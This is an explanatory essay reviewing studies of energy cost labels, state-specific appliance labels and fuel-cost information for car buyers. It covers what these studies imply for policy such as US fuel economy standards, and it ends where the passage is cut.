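# Does better information change decisions? Evidence from energy and insurance, and what it means for AI advice

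## What it means for information to change a decision

Information provision means giving people facts relevant to a choice without changing the options or prices, and leaving the choice to them. Examples include energy labels on refrigerators, calorie counts on menus and risk warnings in investment documents. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces its use as a policy tool in the United States at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Energy labels date from the energy crisis of the 1970s, and France made them compulsory for several appliances in 1976. By 2014, more than 40 countries had labelling rules of some kind, according to *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014).

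Legislators like compulsory disclosure because it looks cheap and leaves people free to choose. Diners who want to lose weight can use a calorie count, and others can ignore it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman make this case in *Disclosure* (2014). They describe themselves as strong proponents but note that little data supports the policies' effectiveness. Harsher critics have called compulsory disclosure "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law".

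The practical question is whether people who choose badly because they lack facts will choose better when given those facts. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this question more pressing because they can explain and advise at very low cost.

### From a fact to a better outcome

A fact helps a person only if they receive it, notice it, understand it, change a belief because of it, and make a different choice that leaves them better off. Any of these steps can fail. Weil and colleagues describe a similar sequence, which they call an "action cycle".

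Sometimes people never receive the information. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of fattier salad dressings left them off, so shoppers had no figure to use. Loewenstein and colleagues review evidence that people seldom treat a missing label as a warning, although in principle it is one.

Website privacy policies reach consumers, but fewer than 3% read them, according to one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite. Laziness is not the only reason, since reading them all would take Americans time worth an estimated $652 billion a year. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) distinguish the overload within a single disclosure from the accumulation of many disclosures. Shortening one document reduces the overload but does little about the accumulation.

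People also misunderstand privacy policies. Three quarters of consumers think that if a website has a privacy policy, it protects their privacy, but these policies are usually meant to get their consent to give some of it up.

A smoker may understand a health warning but assume that it applies to other smokers, so his beliefs don't change. Campaigners may also expect smokers to underestimate the risk when they actually overestimate it. The economist Kip Viscusi found that both smokers and nonsmokers overestimate the risks of smoking, in which case accurate figures could encourage it. That finding is contested. Other work finds that people underestimate the risk to themselves, and Loewenstein and colleagues point out that Viscusi was a paid consultant to cigarette companies.

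A tenant who learns that the landlord's old air conditioner wastes electricity may believe it but have no way to replace the machine. Information can also change a choice for the worse, as when a patient learns that a doctor earns a fee for referrals, stops seeing the doctor altogether, and loses good medical advice.

Losses at each step compound. If 70% of the people who reach each step get past it, only about 17% of the original audience will get through five steps and change their choice.

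Information can also help people who never read it, by changing what sellers do. Weil and colleagues report that some American chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution began to cut it before the public or the press reacted. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) describes something similar in mutual funds, where the duty to publish accurate documents brings lawyers and internal routines into the design of the fund. It relies on interviews with fund professionals, which can show how disclosure changes funds but not how much investors gain. Sellers can also respond badly. For example, a hospital that must report some measures of patient safety may neglect the others or turn away high-risk patients.

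### A changed choice and a better choice

Consider a household buying a window air conditioner. Davis and Metcalf calculate that a medium-sized unit of medium efficiency costs about $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida, where summers are far longer and hotter. The American energy label they studied gave one national figure to both. What matters to the household's finances is the lifetime cost, L:

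L = P + E × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

P is the purchase price, E is the yearly energy cost, r is the discount rate (how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today), and T is the machine's life in years. With a twelve-year life and a 6% discount rate, each dollar of yearly energy cost adds about $8.38 to the lifetime cost.

Suppose a more efficient model uses a sixth less electricity and costs $100 more. In Florida it saves about $53 a year, worth $442 over its life, so the household gains $342. In Washington it saves less than $5 a year, worth $39 over its life, so the household loses $61.

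Suppose the Washington household was going to buy the efficient model and the Florida household the basic one, and accurate local figures lead them to swap. The average efficiency of what they buy stays the same, but together they are about $400 better off. A researcher who counted only sales of efficient models would find no effect. Davis and Metcalf tested for this possibility with state-specific labels. Conversely, a campaign that persuaded both households to buy the efficient model would look successful in the sales figures, even though the Washington household would lose money on the purchase.

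The money people save is also an incomplete measure of how much they benefit. An energy-efficient appliance might be noisier. Information can itself be unpleasant, as Loewenstein and colleagues note of people who keep smoking despite graphic warnings, and a full accounting would include that loss. If disclosure moves many people to cheaper insurance plans, insurers may also raise premiums for everyone, and part of the apparent gain is then a transfer from people who were already choosing well.

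### Why people choose badly

Economists have several standard explanations. The household may not know what an air conditioner costs to run. It may be inattentive, looking at the price and size but not at the running cost on the label. Comparing models also takes effort, especially when the figures for ten models are in ten places. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues use the title phrase for the gap between comparative information being available and people using it. Another explanation is inertia, the tendency to keep what one has because changing it requires doing something, as when a household keeps its old air conditioner or lets its insurance policy renew automatically.

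Ignoring information is not a mistake when learning it would take more effort than it is worth. Economists call this rational inattention. *Rational Inattention and Energy Efficiency* (Sallee 2013) models a buyer who can choose now, using a rough guess about energy costs, or first make an effort to learn the true costs. The buyer makes the effort only if the expected improvement in the choice is worth at least as much as the effort. Suppose an evening of research has a one in ten chance of changing the Florida household's choice, and the change would save $342. The research is then worth about $34, and many people value a free evening more than that.

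Rational inattention can therefore persist only where each person loses little, though the total loss can still be large. In Sallee's simulation of the car market, the average loss from incomplete fuel information was roughly $100 to $300 per vehicle, and even $100 per vehicle comes to $1.5 billion a year across the United States. Forcing people to study the information may not make them better off, because the effort is a real burden. Making the information easier to use reduces that burden.

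Much of this debate concerns the energy-efficiency gap, the claim that people buy less efficient products than would save them money. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, give it a precise form. In slightly simplified notation, a household buys the efficient model if

γS − u > c

where S is the discounted value of the energy saved, u is any cost the analyst cannot see (such as noise), c is the extra purchase price, and γ is the weight the household gives to the savings. A household that counts savings in full has γ = 1. The gap exists if γ is below 1.

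It is hard to tell γ from u because either can lead to the same purchase. The Florida household, with S at $442 and c at $100, will buy the basic model if it gives the savings less than about 23% of their true weight. It will also buy the basic model if it weighs the savings correctly but would pay more than $342 to avoid the noise. Better information would help only in the first case.

Estimates of the energy-efficiency gap have often ignored this problem. The consultancy McKinsey calculated in 2009 that investing $520 billion in efficiency could save the United States more than $1.2 trillion. Allcott and Greenstone concluded that the profitable opportunities people had missed were substantially smaller than such engineering calculations implied, and that much of the evidence fell short of modern standards. A year later, Sallee wrote that it was still unsettled whether the gap existed.

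### Information, recommendation and directive intervention

The household could get three kinds of help. A label showing the yearly running cost in the household's state is information. A recommendation names the option the household should take or ranks the options, as when a shop assistant or software picks out one model as the best buy. A directive intervention changes the options, their prices or what happens if the household does nothing. The government might ban the least efficient models, subsidise the efficient one or tax electricity. An online shop might make the efficient model the default by placing it in the basket and letting the buyer remove it.

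Information and recommendations overlap. Star ratings and letter grades, for example, combine many facts into a ranking, and whoever designs the scale decides what matters. SIEPR's *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?* describes a trial that clearly separated the two. One group of people choosing drug insurance saw personalised cost estimates, and another saw the same estimates with certain plans marked as recommended.

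A recommendation spares the household most of the work of understanding and comparing options, but the household then has to rely on the adviser's competence and motives. That reliance carries some risk. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which people took advice at face value from sources with conflicts of interest.

Directive interventions can work on people who notice nothing, but they also affect people who were already choosing well. A national standard that removed the basic model from shops would save the inattentive Florida household $342 and cost the Washington household $61. Regulators can reduce this problem by tailoring the rule to each region. From January 2015, the United States set higher minimum efficiency standards for air conditioners and heat pumps made for its two southern regions than for those made for the north.

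Allcott and Greenstone argue that the right policy depends on the problem. If households lack information, the best policy is to supply it, and subsidies or standards may be worthwhile where that does not fully work. But generating electricity also harms other people through pollution and climate change, and even a perfectly informed household has no financial reason to count that harm. A tax that adds the cost of the harm to the price of energy addresses this problem directly.

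### What a trial can show

If shoppers who read energy labels buy more efficient machines, that is weak evidence that the labels work, because people who already care about energy are more likely to read them. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people to a treatment or comparison group by chance. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in income, climate and concern for the environment, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) puts this in terms of standard theory, in which choices depend on preferences, constraints and beliefs. The experimenter varies only what people know.

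In practice it is hard to vary only the information. A letter about running costs supplies a number, but it also makes the recipient think about running costs. If the comparison group gets no letter, the trial measures both effects together. Davis and Metcalf avoided this by giving both groups the same amount of information and varying only the figures and the description of their basis. A trial that mails letters at random also measures the effect of mailing them, averaged over all recipients, including those who threw the envelope away. That average is the right measure for a government deciding whether to send letters, but it understates the effect of the facts on people who read them. Averages can also hide changes in belief, because some people start out guessing too high and others too low, and their corrections can cancel out. Haaland and colleagues therefore advise asking about beliefs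 beforehand.

Trials also differ in what they count as a result.

| Measure | In the air-conditioner case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choice | The model a person picks in a survey | Whether the person would pay for it |
| Intention | A plan to buy an efficient model | Whether the plan survives |
| Self-report | What the person later recalls buying or doing | Errors of memory, and the wish to look sensible |
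| Purchase | The model the household paid for | How much the household runs it |
| Meter reading | The electricity the home used | What caused the change, and whether the home stayed comfortable |

Loewenstein and colleagues expect hypothetical choices to overstate the effect of information, because saying one will act is easier than acting and a survey draws more attention to the disclosure than a shop does. Davis and Metcalf are less sure about the direction of the bias, because people with no money at stake may also answer quickly and skip the fine print, which would make a good label look less effective than it is. A hypothetical study cannot show from its own data which effect is larger. For labels, overstatement seems the more serious risk, since a survey that omits brand, size and colour gives people little to look at except price and running cost.

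Purchases and meter readings record what people do rather than what they say they would do, but they need interpretation too. A household with a more efficient air conditioner may run it for longer because each hour costs less. The home is then cooler, but the meter shows a smaller saving than the purchase would predict. Field experiments are also more expensive and harder to run, which helps explain why so many studies of disclosure measure only hypothetical choices.

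## Energy cost labels on appliances

American law requires every major household appliance on sale to carry a yellow EnergyGuide label. The label prominently displays an estimated yearly energy cost in dollars. A scale shows where that cost falls among similar models, and smaller text explains the calculation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule and prescribes the layout in detail.

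When Davis and Metcalf studied the label in 2014, its dollar figure was based on a national average electricity price and a standard number of hours of use. A line below it read, "Your cost will depend on your utility rates and use." Davis and Metcalf tested whether people adjust this figure for their own rates and use, and whether they choose better when the label shows a figure for their state.

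### The cost of running one air conditioner

An air conditioner's energy efficiency ratio (EER) is its cooling capacity, in British thermal units (Btu) per hour, divided by the electricity it draws, in watts. A 10,000 Btu unit with an EER of 10 draws 1,000 watts, or 1 kilowatt, so its yearly running cost is the hours of use times the price of a kilowatt-hour. The unit costs $316 a year to run in Florida, based on about 2,771 hours at about 11.4 cents, and $28 in Washington, based on a little over 300 hours at just under 9 cents. The national averages of 1,265 hours and 12.4 cents give $157, which is more than five times the true cost in Washington and half the true cost in Florida.

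One menu in the experiment offered three 10,000 Btu units, with EERs of 7.8, 11.0 and 13.1. The lifetime costs below assume a twelve-year life. They count each extra dollar of yearly running cost as equivalent to about $5.75 on the purchase price, which is the average trade-off participants made.

| | Basic (EER 7.8) | Middle (EER 11.0) | Top (EER 13.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $200 | $420 | $550 |
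| Yearly cost, national averages | $201 | $143 | $120 |
| Lifetime cost, national averages | $1,356 | $1,240 | $1,238 |
| Lifetime cost, Washington | $406 | $566 | $673 |
| Lifetime cost, Florida | $2,528 | $2,071 | $1,936 |

Based on the national figures, the middle and top models have almost the same lifetime cost, so a buyer who would rather not pay more up front might sensibly choose the middle one. Over its life, that model costs $160 more than the basic model in Washington and $135 more than the top model in Florida. The buyer has therefore spent too much on efficiency in Washington and too little in Florida, despite using the label as its designers intended.

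### What Davis and Metcalf found

The 2,440 participants came from a nationally representative online panel. Davis and Metcalf asked them to imagine buying an air conditioner for one room and to make three choices, each among three models. The efficiency ratings stayed the same across the choices, but the prices of the two more efficient models varied. Davis and Metcalf told participants that the models differed only in price and running cost, and invited them to use a calculator.

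The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either national or state-specific costs. They rescaled the cost range for each state, so even the marker on the scale stayed in the same place on both versions of the label.

Davis and Metcalf's national label assumed 1,265 hours of use. The official label then in shops assumed 750 hours, an old industry rule of thumb, and would have shown about $93 for the EER 10 unit. Using the higher number made the control group's cost figure more accurate for Florida and less accurate for Washington. The experiment may therefore understate how much buyers in hot states would gain from replacing the official label, and overstate the gain in cool states.

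People who saw state-specific costs chose units that were $3.44 more expensive on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and that cost $2.36 less a year to run. Together these lowered lifetime cost by $10.12, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $3 to $17.50. That is less than 1% of the lifetime cost of a typical choice. The average conceals opposite movements in different parts of the country:

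| States, by yearly running cost | Change in purchase price | Change in yearly energy cost | Change in lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −$12.49 | +$0.99 | −$6.78 |
| Middle third | +$1.50 | −$0.02 | +$1.37 |
| Highest third | +$22.86 | −$7.98 | −$23.06 |

In the middle third, where the national figure was already close to the local one, none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. In the other two groups, people's choices shifted in the direction that saved them money.

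People who saw national costs chose efficiency levels that had no detectable relation to local electricity prices or cooling hours. Among people who saw state costs, those in states with more cooling hours chose more efficient models. The estimates imply that going from Maine's 310 cooling hours to Florida's 2,771 raised the average EER chosen by only about one point, when the available models ranged from 7.8 to 13.1.

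The size of the saving depends on how much people value future money. The $5.75 rate implies that participants discounted future savings by 13.7% a year. At 6.7% the average saving would be $15.60, and at 19.8% it would be $7.09. Davis and Metcalf inferred their rate from the participants' choices, so if people gave running costs too little weight because they were not paying attention, the calculation counts that inattention as impatience and understates the value of better labels to them.

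### Better choices without understanding

Right after participants made their choices, Davis and Metcalf asked them which electricity price the labels had used. Of those who had seen state-specific labels, 17% correctly said it was their state's price, 31% thought it was the national average, and 52% were not sure. Of those who had seen national labels, 34% answered correctly. Participants could not look back at the labels, so the question partly tested memory.

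Two other questions did not depend on remembering the label. Only 20% of participants knew whether electricity in their state cost more or less than the national average, and 40% knew whether air-conditioner use there was higher or lower. Shoppers who don't know this cannot adjust a national figure for their state, even if they read the small print.

People most likely read the one large number, took it at face value and ignored the rest. They chose better without understanding the figure, because someone had done the local calculation for them. For a label designer, an accurate headline figure is therefore worth much more than a warning that the figure may not apply. Shoppers also depend heavily on whoever calculates the figure, since the control group followed a misleading number just as readily.

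Davis and Metcalf consider this rational inattention rather than a mistake, since each buyer has only about $10 at stake. But Americans bought about 4.4 million room air conditioners a year, so $10.12 per unit adds up to $44.5 million a year.

State-specific labels would be awkward to introduce in shops because manufacturers often attach labels before they know where an appliance is going, and they frequently reroute stock between states. Davis and Metcalf suggest regional labels, or a code that shoppers scan with a phone to see local costs. The code would be very cheap to print, but it would help only people who scan it, and most participants seem not to have looked past the largest number. Brocklehurst, who reviewed running-cost labels, doubts that customising them is practical even for areas as large as a state. Online shops could show local costs more easily because they usually know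 where they will deliver the appliance.

A bigger uncertainty is whether people would respond the same way when spending their own money. Davis and Metcalf could not repeat the experiment in shops because replacing the official labels would have been illegal, so they looked at sales of central air conditioners in 2009. Models with the government's Energy Star efficiency certification had their largest market shares in the Northeast and upper Midwest, and across states the share was slightly lower where running costs were higher (a correlation of −0.23). This fits the idea that buyers ignore local costs, but there are other explanations. For example, air conditioning is less common in the north, so buyers there tend to be richer.

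The Cato Institute's *Are Consumers Attentive to Local Energy Costs?*, however, summarises research on appliance sales suggesting that buyers do consider local energy costs rather than relying only on national averages. If so, some shoppers already make the adjustment that the survey participants did not, and state-specific labels would help them less than the experiment implies.

### Letter grades and money figures

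The European Union's label puts products into coloured efficiency classes. At the time of the European trials described below, the top class was A+++. The EU has since returned to a scale from A to G.

A grade is quick to read, but it leaves out much of what determines a household's costs. The EER 13.1 air conditioner would earn the best grade of the three in both Washington and Florida, but over its life it costs the most of the three in Washington and the least in Florida. EU classes also take an appliance's size into account, so a large refrigerator can have a better grade than a small one and still have a higher electricity bill. For example, the large one might be graded A+++ and use 200 kilowatt-hours a year, while the small one is graded A+ and uses 190. Grades also have sharp boundaries, so nearly identical products can receive different letters.

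In the UK government's *Effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, participants found it hard to work out from the label how a product would affect their finances.

Some people seem to value a good efficiency grade for its own sake. Newell and Siikamäki showed 1,248 households different labels for hypothetical water heaters. Simple information on running costs encouraged investment in efficiency the most. Grades and endorsements also had a substantial effect, possibly pushing people towards more efficiency than made economic sense. In Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), about 5,000 households chose among hypothetical refrigerators, and many valued a better efficiency class at more than the energy it saved was worth. Showing running costs as well made people pay more attention to them and less to differences in class.

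Money figures can therefore lower the efficiency of the appliances people buy as well as raise it. A shopper about to pay €150 extra for a better letter rating may find the cheaper model more attractive after learning that the better rating saves €8 a year. That might be a better decision for the shopper, but it would be a failure for a programme meant to cut energy use.

A cost figure on a label covers only what the household pays, so a buyer who looks at nothing else will ignore the pollution from generating the electricity. It also depends on assumptions about prices and use that the buyer may not share. A yearly cost can look trivial beside the purchase price, while a fifteen-year total looks large and, unless discounted, counts a euro saved in the last year as much as a euro today.

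### Trials with real money

*How effective is the European Union energy label?* (Andor, Gerster and Götte, 2019) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label. In a randomised trial using light bulbs, one group saw the EU label, another saw detailed lifetime costs, and a control group saw no energy information. Participants' answers about what they would pay had real consequences. The EU label did not increase demand for efficient bulbs compared with no information, while lifetime costs considerably raised what people would pay for efficiency.

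The result for grades is surprising because people respond strongly to them in hypothetical choices. People may say they value a good grade and then not pay extra for it. But light bulbs are cheap and simple, so a grade might matter more for an appliance that a household will keep for years.

*A randomized trial of energy cost information provision alongside energy-efficiency classes* (d'Adda, Gao and Tavoni, 2022) tested a larger purchase, following 126,614 customers who looked at refrigerators at an online retailer. All of them could see the EU energy-efficiency class, and some also saw running costs. According to its registration, *Salience of the energy-efficiency trade-off and purchase of energy efficient appliances* (d'Adda, 2019), the trial ran from June to October 2018 and compared no cost figure, a one-year cost and a fifteen-year cost, with about 5,000 purchases expected in each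 group.

Customers who saw the energy costs bought cheaper refrigerators in lower efficiency classes, but the energy costs and total costs of what they bought were similar to those in the comparison group. This is possible because efficiency classes are only loosely related to running costs. A shopper who sees that a lower-graded model costs no more to run has little reason to pay for a higher grade. These customers also searched for longer and gave more attention to products in low classes, so the information took up some of their time without producing a clear saving in total cost.

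The trial provides strong evidence about online shopping because it recorded real searches and purchases on a large scale. But the retailer used browser cookies to assign customers to versions of the page, so someone who browsed on a phone and bought on a laptop could have seen two versions. This would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

The most encouraging field result comes from Switzerland. In *Can information about energy costs affect consumers' choices?*, Boogen, Daminato and colleagues (2022) worked with two electricity companies and randomly assigned 40,000 of their customers to a treatment or control group. They invited the treatment households to complete a survey and have a free home visit, where student assistants recorded the make and model of their appliances. In February 2018, each of these households received a letter listing the running costs of its current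 appliances, the price and running cost of comparable new models, and the yearly saving from switching to one graded A+++. The average household could save about 110 Swiss francs a year by replacing every appliance covered.

The letter came close to a recommendation because it gave the calculated saving from a particular class of product.

The analysis covers 546 households, 368 of which had received the letter. About 17% of control households bought at least one new appliance during the roughly one-year study. The share was about 2.5 percentage points higher among households that received the letter, a difference well within the range of chance. The letter had a clearer effect on what people bought. Among the 101 households that purchased an appliance, those with the letter chose models that used about 14% less electricity for the same amount of use. In the control group, 27% bought only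 A+++ appliances, and the rate was about 27 percentage points higher among those with the letter.

The treated buyers do not seem to have paid more for this efficiency. Boogen and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for household characteristics, these buyers paid about a quarter less for their appliances and had lower lifetime costs. Both estimates are imprecise because that part of the analysis included fewer than 100 buyers.

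The results warrant caution for three reasons. The analysis included fewer than 2% of the customers originally selected, and people who volunteer for an energy survey and a home visit are probably more interested in the subject than most. The 14% figure compares only households that bought something, so it could be misleading if the letter changed who bought as well as what they bought. Finally, the treatment households had the visit before making their purchases and the control households had it afterwards, so the visit itself may have made the treatment group think about their old appliances.

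Boogen and colleagues tested this last possibility by comparing households with different amounts to gain. They ranked households by potential saving relative to the price of a new appliance, and those in the upper half became about 8 percentage points more likely to buy one. Households with little to gain did not respond, although they had received the same visit. This suggests that the figures in the letter mattered, but the visit may have made people take them more seriously.

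The wording of a cost label also matters. *Energy labels that make cents* (2025) describes a trial that the Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, ran with the retailer Appliances Online. One label presented lifetime running costs as losses that a buyer could avoid by choosing an efficient model. It did no better than the existing energy rating label at encouraging interest in efficient appliances. BETA suggests that the wording may have confused online shoppers, who are more used to simple invitations to save money.

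### Why the results differ

Cost labels changed decisions in some trials where people spent real money, as well as in surveys. Showing lifetime costs raised willingness to pay in the real-stakes experiment with light bulbs, and the Swiss households bought more efficient appliances with their own money.

Surveys probably exaggerate how much attention people give to labels, because a real refrigerator also has to fit the kitchen and hold enough food. The UK government study included interviews with ten people about how they shop for electrical appliances. They mostly prioritized the purchase price and practical features, such as a fridge's size and capacity.

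The comparison groups in these trials also saw different information. Davis and Metcalf replaced an inaccurate cost with a better one. Andor, Gerster and Götte compared lifetime costs with no energy information, which left much more room for improvement. D'Adda and colleagues added costs to a page that already showed a grade, so part of the effect came from weakening the grade's influence. Because the trials tested different changes, a cost figure could help in one and do little in another.

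Timing and tailoring may explain some of the Swiss result. The letter reached people at home, before most of them had started shopping, and compared new models with the machines they already owned. A general label doesn't make that comparison, and it competes for attention with everything else in the shop. Some buyers may also know the relevant costs already, which is one possible reason fuel cost information had no detectable effect on American car buyers.

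A field trial that records only the average efficiency of the products sold could miss the kind of benefit that Davis and Metcalf found. To detect it, researchers would need to know where and, ideally, how much each appliance would be used.

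## Fuel cost information for car buyers

A car costs far more to run than an air conditioner, often well over $1,000 a year in fuel alone, so buyers have more reason to estimate the cost accurately. New cars in the United States carry a fuel economy label in the window, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a website for comparing models. Yet in an earlier survey by the economist Hunt Allcott, 40% of American car buyers said they had not thought about fuel costs at all when choosing a car.

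Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, tested in two experiments whether giving people fuel cost information would lead them to buy more efficient cars. They also used the results to ask how strict a fuel economy standard could be justified by buyers' poor information.

### Why the standards relied on buyers' mistakes

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, during an oil supply crisis, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The standards apply to the average fuel economy of the cars each carmaker sells, so a company can sell some inefficient cars if it also sells enough efficient ones.

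In 2012, the government estimated that its standards for 2011 to 2025 would cost $125 billion. It expected $61 billion in benefits from less pollution and greater energy security, and $540 billion in savings for drivers, mostly on petrol. Drivers' savings alone would therefore exceed the cost by $415 billion.

The government had to explain why people would need a regulation to make them buy efficient cars if these cars save their owners so much money. It suggested that buyers may lack the information to value future fuel savings, or may pay more attention to size and status. This is the energy-efficiency gap again, and the evidence for it in the car market is mixed. Allcott and Knittel cite a 2010 review of 25 studies, of which 12 concluded that buyers undervalue fuel economy, five that they overvalue it, and eight that they do neither systematically.

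### The two experiments

The first experiment took place at seven Ford dealerships between December 2012 and April 2014. Research assistants offered customers a $10 gift card for taking a survey on a tablet. The survey asked which cars they were considering, how far they drove and how long they expected to keep the car. The tablet then randomly assigned half of the customers to receive information about fuel costs.

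The first screen shown to the treatment group explained why miles per gallon (mpg) can mislead. Going from 12 to 14 mpg saves about 119 gallons over 10,000 miles, while going from 22 to 24 mpg saves only about 38. The second screen showed yearly and lifetime fuel costs for the person's current car and the cars they were considering, based on their own mileage and the petrol price they expected. It also expressed the differences as familiar purchases. In one example, choosing a Ford Fiesta over a Crown Victoria would save $8,689 over the car's lifetime, or 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. A third screen compared versions of the same model.

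The second experiment, in March 2015, gave similar information to members of an online panel who planned to buy a car within six months. The information also covered the most efficient car in the same class as each person's first choice. The control group saw unrelated facts about the car industry in the same format.

Allcott and Knittel checked that people absorbed the information. Online participants had to answer a quiz question about each screen correctly before they could continue, and 69% got the main question right on the first try. At the dealerships, the assistants recorded that about 85% of the treatment group completed the session. Months later, the researchers asked participants in both experiments what they had bought.

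| | Ford dealerships | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the final sample | 375 | 1,489 |
| Average difference between first and second choice | 8.5 mpg | 5.4 mpg |
| Same difference in yearly fuel cost | $523 | $245 |
| Share whose cost estimates put the two cars in the right order | 47% | 33% |
| Effect on fuel use of the car bought, gallons per 100 miles (standard error) | +0.11 (0.11) | +0.03 (0.04) |
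| Largest gain in fuel economy within the 90% confidence interval | 1.08 mpg | 0.29 mpg |
| The same after reweighting to resemble US new-car buyers | 3.14 mpg | 0.62 mpg |

Fuel cost information could have mattered a lot, because people were choosing between cars with quite different fuel costs and many estimated the same cost for both. However, their errors were not clearly biased in one direction. The median dealership customer overestimated the fuel cost of their first choice by 20%, while the median online participant was almost exactly right.

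### A small change in opinion and none in purchases

Immediately after the online session, people in the treatment group reported a slightly higher chance of buying the more efficient of their two cars. The shift was equivalent to going from 25 to 25.2 mpg.

The same people rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and offered $92 less for a hypothetical improvement of 5 mpg. A person can care less about fuel economy in general and still move towards the efficient car after learning which one it is. It is harder to explain why the information made fuel economy seem less important. The control group offered only $464 for the improvement, which would have saved about $266 a year and so paid for itself in under two years. This means people probably weren't overestimating the savings before they saw the information.

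When Allcott and Knittel repeated the questions four to eighteen months later, the effects on attitudes to fuel economy had disappeared.

Neither experiment had a detectable effect on the fuel economy of the cars people bought. Both point estimates are slightly in the direction of less efficient cars, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The estimates are precise enough for Allcott and Knittel to reject, with 90% confidence, that the information led more than about 6% of buyers to switch from the less efficient to the more efficient of their two cars. They also found no effects among people who were less sure what they wanted, had done less research, were comparing cars with more varied fuel economy, or bought soon after the session.

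### From an information effect to a justified standard

Allcott and Knittel then built a model in which a fuel-economy standard makes up for buyers' misperceptions. If petrol is $3 a gallon, then over 100,000 miles, without discounting, a 20-mpg car uses $15,000 of petrol and a 25-mpg car uses $12,000, a saving of $3,000. A buyer who perceives only 80% of fuel costs thinks the saving is $2,400. If the 25-mpg car costs $2,700 more to buy, she chooses the 20-mpg car and ends up $300 worse off.

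Either accurate information or the right standard would correct her mistake. In the model, a carmaker must hold credits for every car it sells, in proportion to the fuel the car uses per mile, and it passes the cost on to the buyer. If the credits add $3,000 to the price of the less efficient car and $2,400 to the price of the efficient one, the difference in price falls to $2,100. That is less than the $2,400 she thinks the efficient car will save her, so she buys it.

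In general, and in slightly simplified notation, the buyer perceives the lifetime cost of a car as

c + te + (1 + b)χe

where c is the cost of making the car, e is the fuel it uses per mile, t is the credit price per unit of e, and χ is the true lifetime cost of fuel per unit of e. The buyer's error is b, which is −0.2 in the example. If the regulator sets t equal to −bχ, the credit cost exactly cancels the error and leaves c + χe, the true lifetime cost. Every buyer then chooses the car that a fully informed person would choose.

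If correcting car buyers' misperceptions would raise average fuel economy by Q miles per gallon, the best standard for dealing with those misperceptions would therefore raise it by Q too. A trial that estimates Q also estimates the effect of that standard, even if nobody could afford to give every car buyer in the country a personal session.

The result assumes that buyers all make the same proportional error, or that their errors vary independently of fuel use and of what they want from a car. It also assumes that carmakers compete perfectly and offer a fixed set of models, and that credits depend only on fuel use. Actual CAFE targets also vary with vehicle size, which weakens the incentive to buy a smaller vehicle.

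### How Q compares with the standards

New vehicles averaged 19.9 mpg in 2005 and 25.6 mpg in 2016. Allcott and Knittel expected the average to reach 36.1 mpg in 2025 under the standards then planned. If the average would have stayed at roughly its 2005 level without tighter rules, the standards required increases of 5.7 mpg by 2016 and 16.2 mpg by 2025.

Even the upper limits on Q in the main estimates, 1.08 and 0.29 mpg, are far smaller. The increase to 2025 is 15 times the first and more than 50 times the second. The reweighted dealership sample is the least favourable to the paper's argument. Its upper limit of 3.14 mpg is more than half the increase to 2016, but less than a fifth of the increase to 2025.

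The 2025 standard never took effect as written because a rule for 2021 to 2026 replaced it, according to the International Energy Agency's *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Final Rule*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, tightened them in 2022 and in 2024 issued a rule that would have raised them to 50.4 mpg by 2031. In July 2025, Congress cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero. On 28 September 2026, the Trump administration lowered the 2031 figure to about 34.9 mpg, as reported in Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). The change will mainly affect cars from the 2028 model year onwards. Environmental groups and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued within days, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit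 challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (2026).

These recent figures come from laboratory tests, which give higher numbers than ordinary driving. In laboratory terms, the government's old forecast for 2025 was 46.2 mpg. Allcott and Knittel's conversion would turn 34.9 mpg into about 27 mpg, roughly 7 mpg above the 2005 average. So even the weakened standard looks too strict for Q to justify, although the 2005 average is a poor guide to what carmakers would sell in 2031 without any rule.

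The dispute over the new rule is partly about the same question about buyers. The administration expects the rule to reduce the average price of a new car by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund responds that drivers will spend $1,600 more on petrol, a figure from NHTSA's own analysis. But carmakers remain free to sell efficient cars, and a buyer who knows the fuel costs and still prefers a cheaper, less efficient car is not obviously worse off. The extra spending on petrol is clearly a loss to buyers only if they choose badly or can no longer buy the efficient cars they want.

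The EPA faced a similar choice when it removed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) includes some scenarios that count only the first two and a half years of fuel costs and others without that limit. The limit makes sense if buyers who ignore later fuel costs are acting on their real preferences, but if they are making a mistake, it leaves out most of what that mistake costs them.

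### Did the experiments measure Q?

Q is the effect of removing every misperception, and a few minutes with a tablet may not remove them all. Allcott and Knittel acknowledge that people may forget the information or receive it at the wrong time. The information's effect on the online group's answers faded, which suggests that some people did forget, although the effect was no larger among people who bought sooner. Some may not have trusted the figures. Others may have understood them but found it too much effort to weigh them against everything else that matters in a car.

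Also, only 49% of dealership buyers and 35% of online buyers bought one of the two models they had named first. The rest may never have seen a tailored fuel cost figure for the car they bought.

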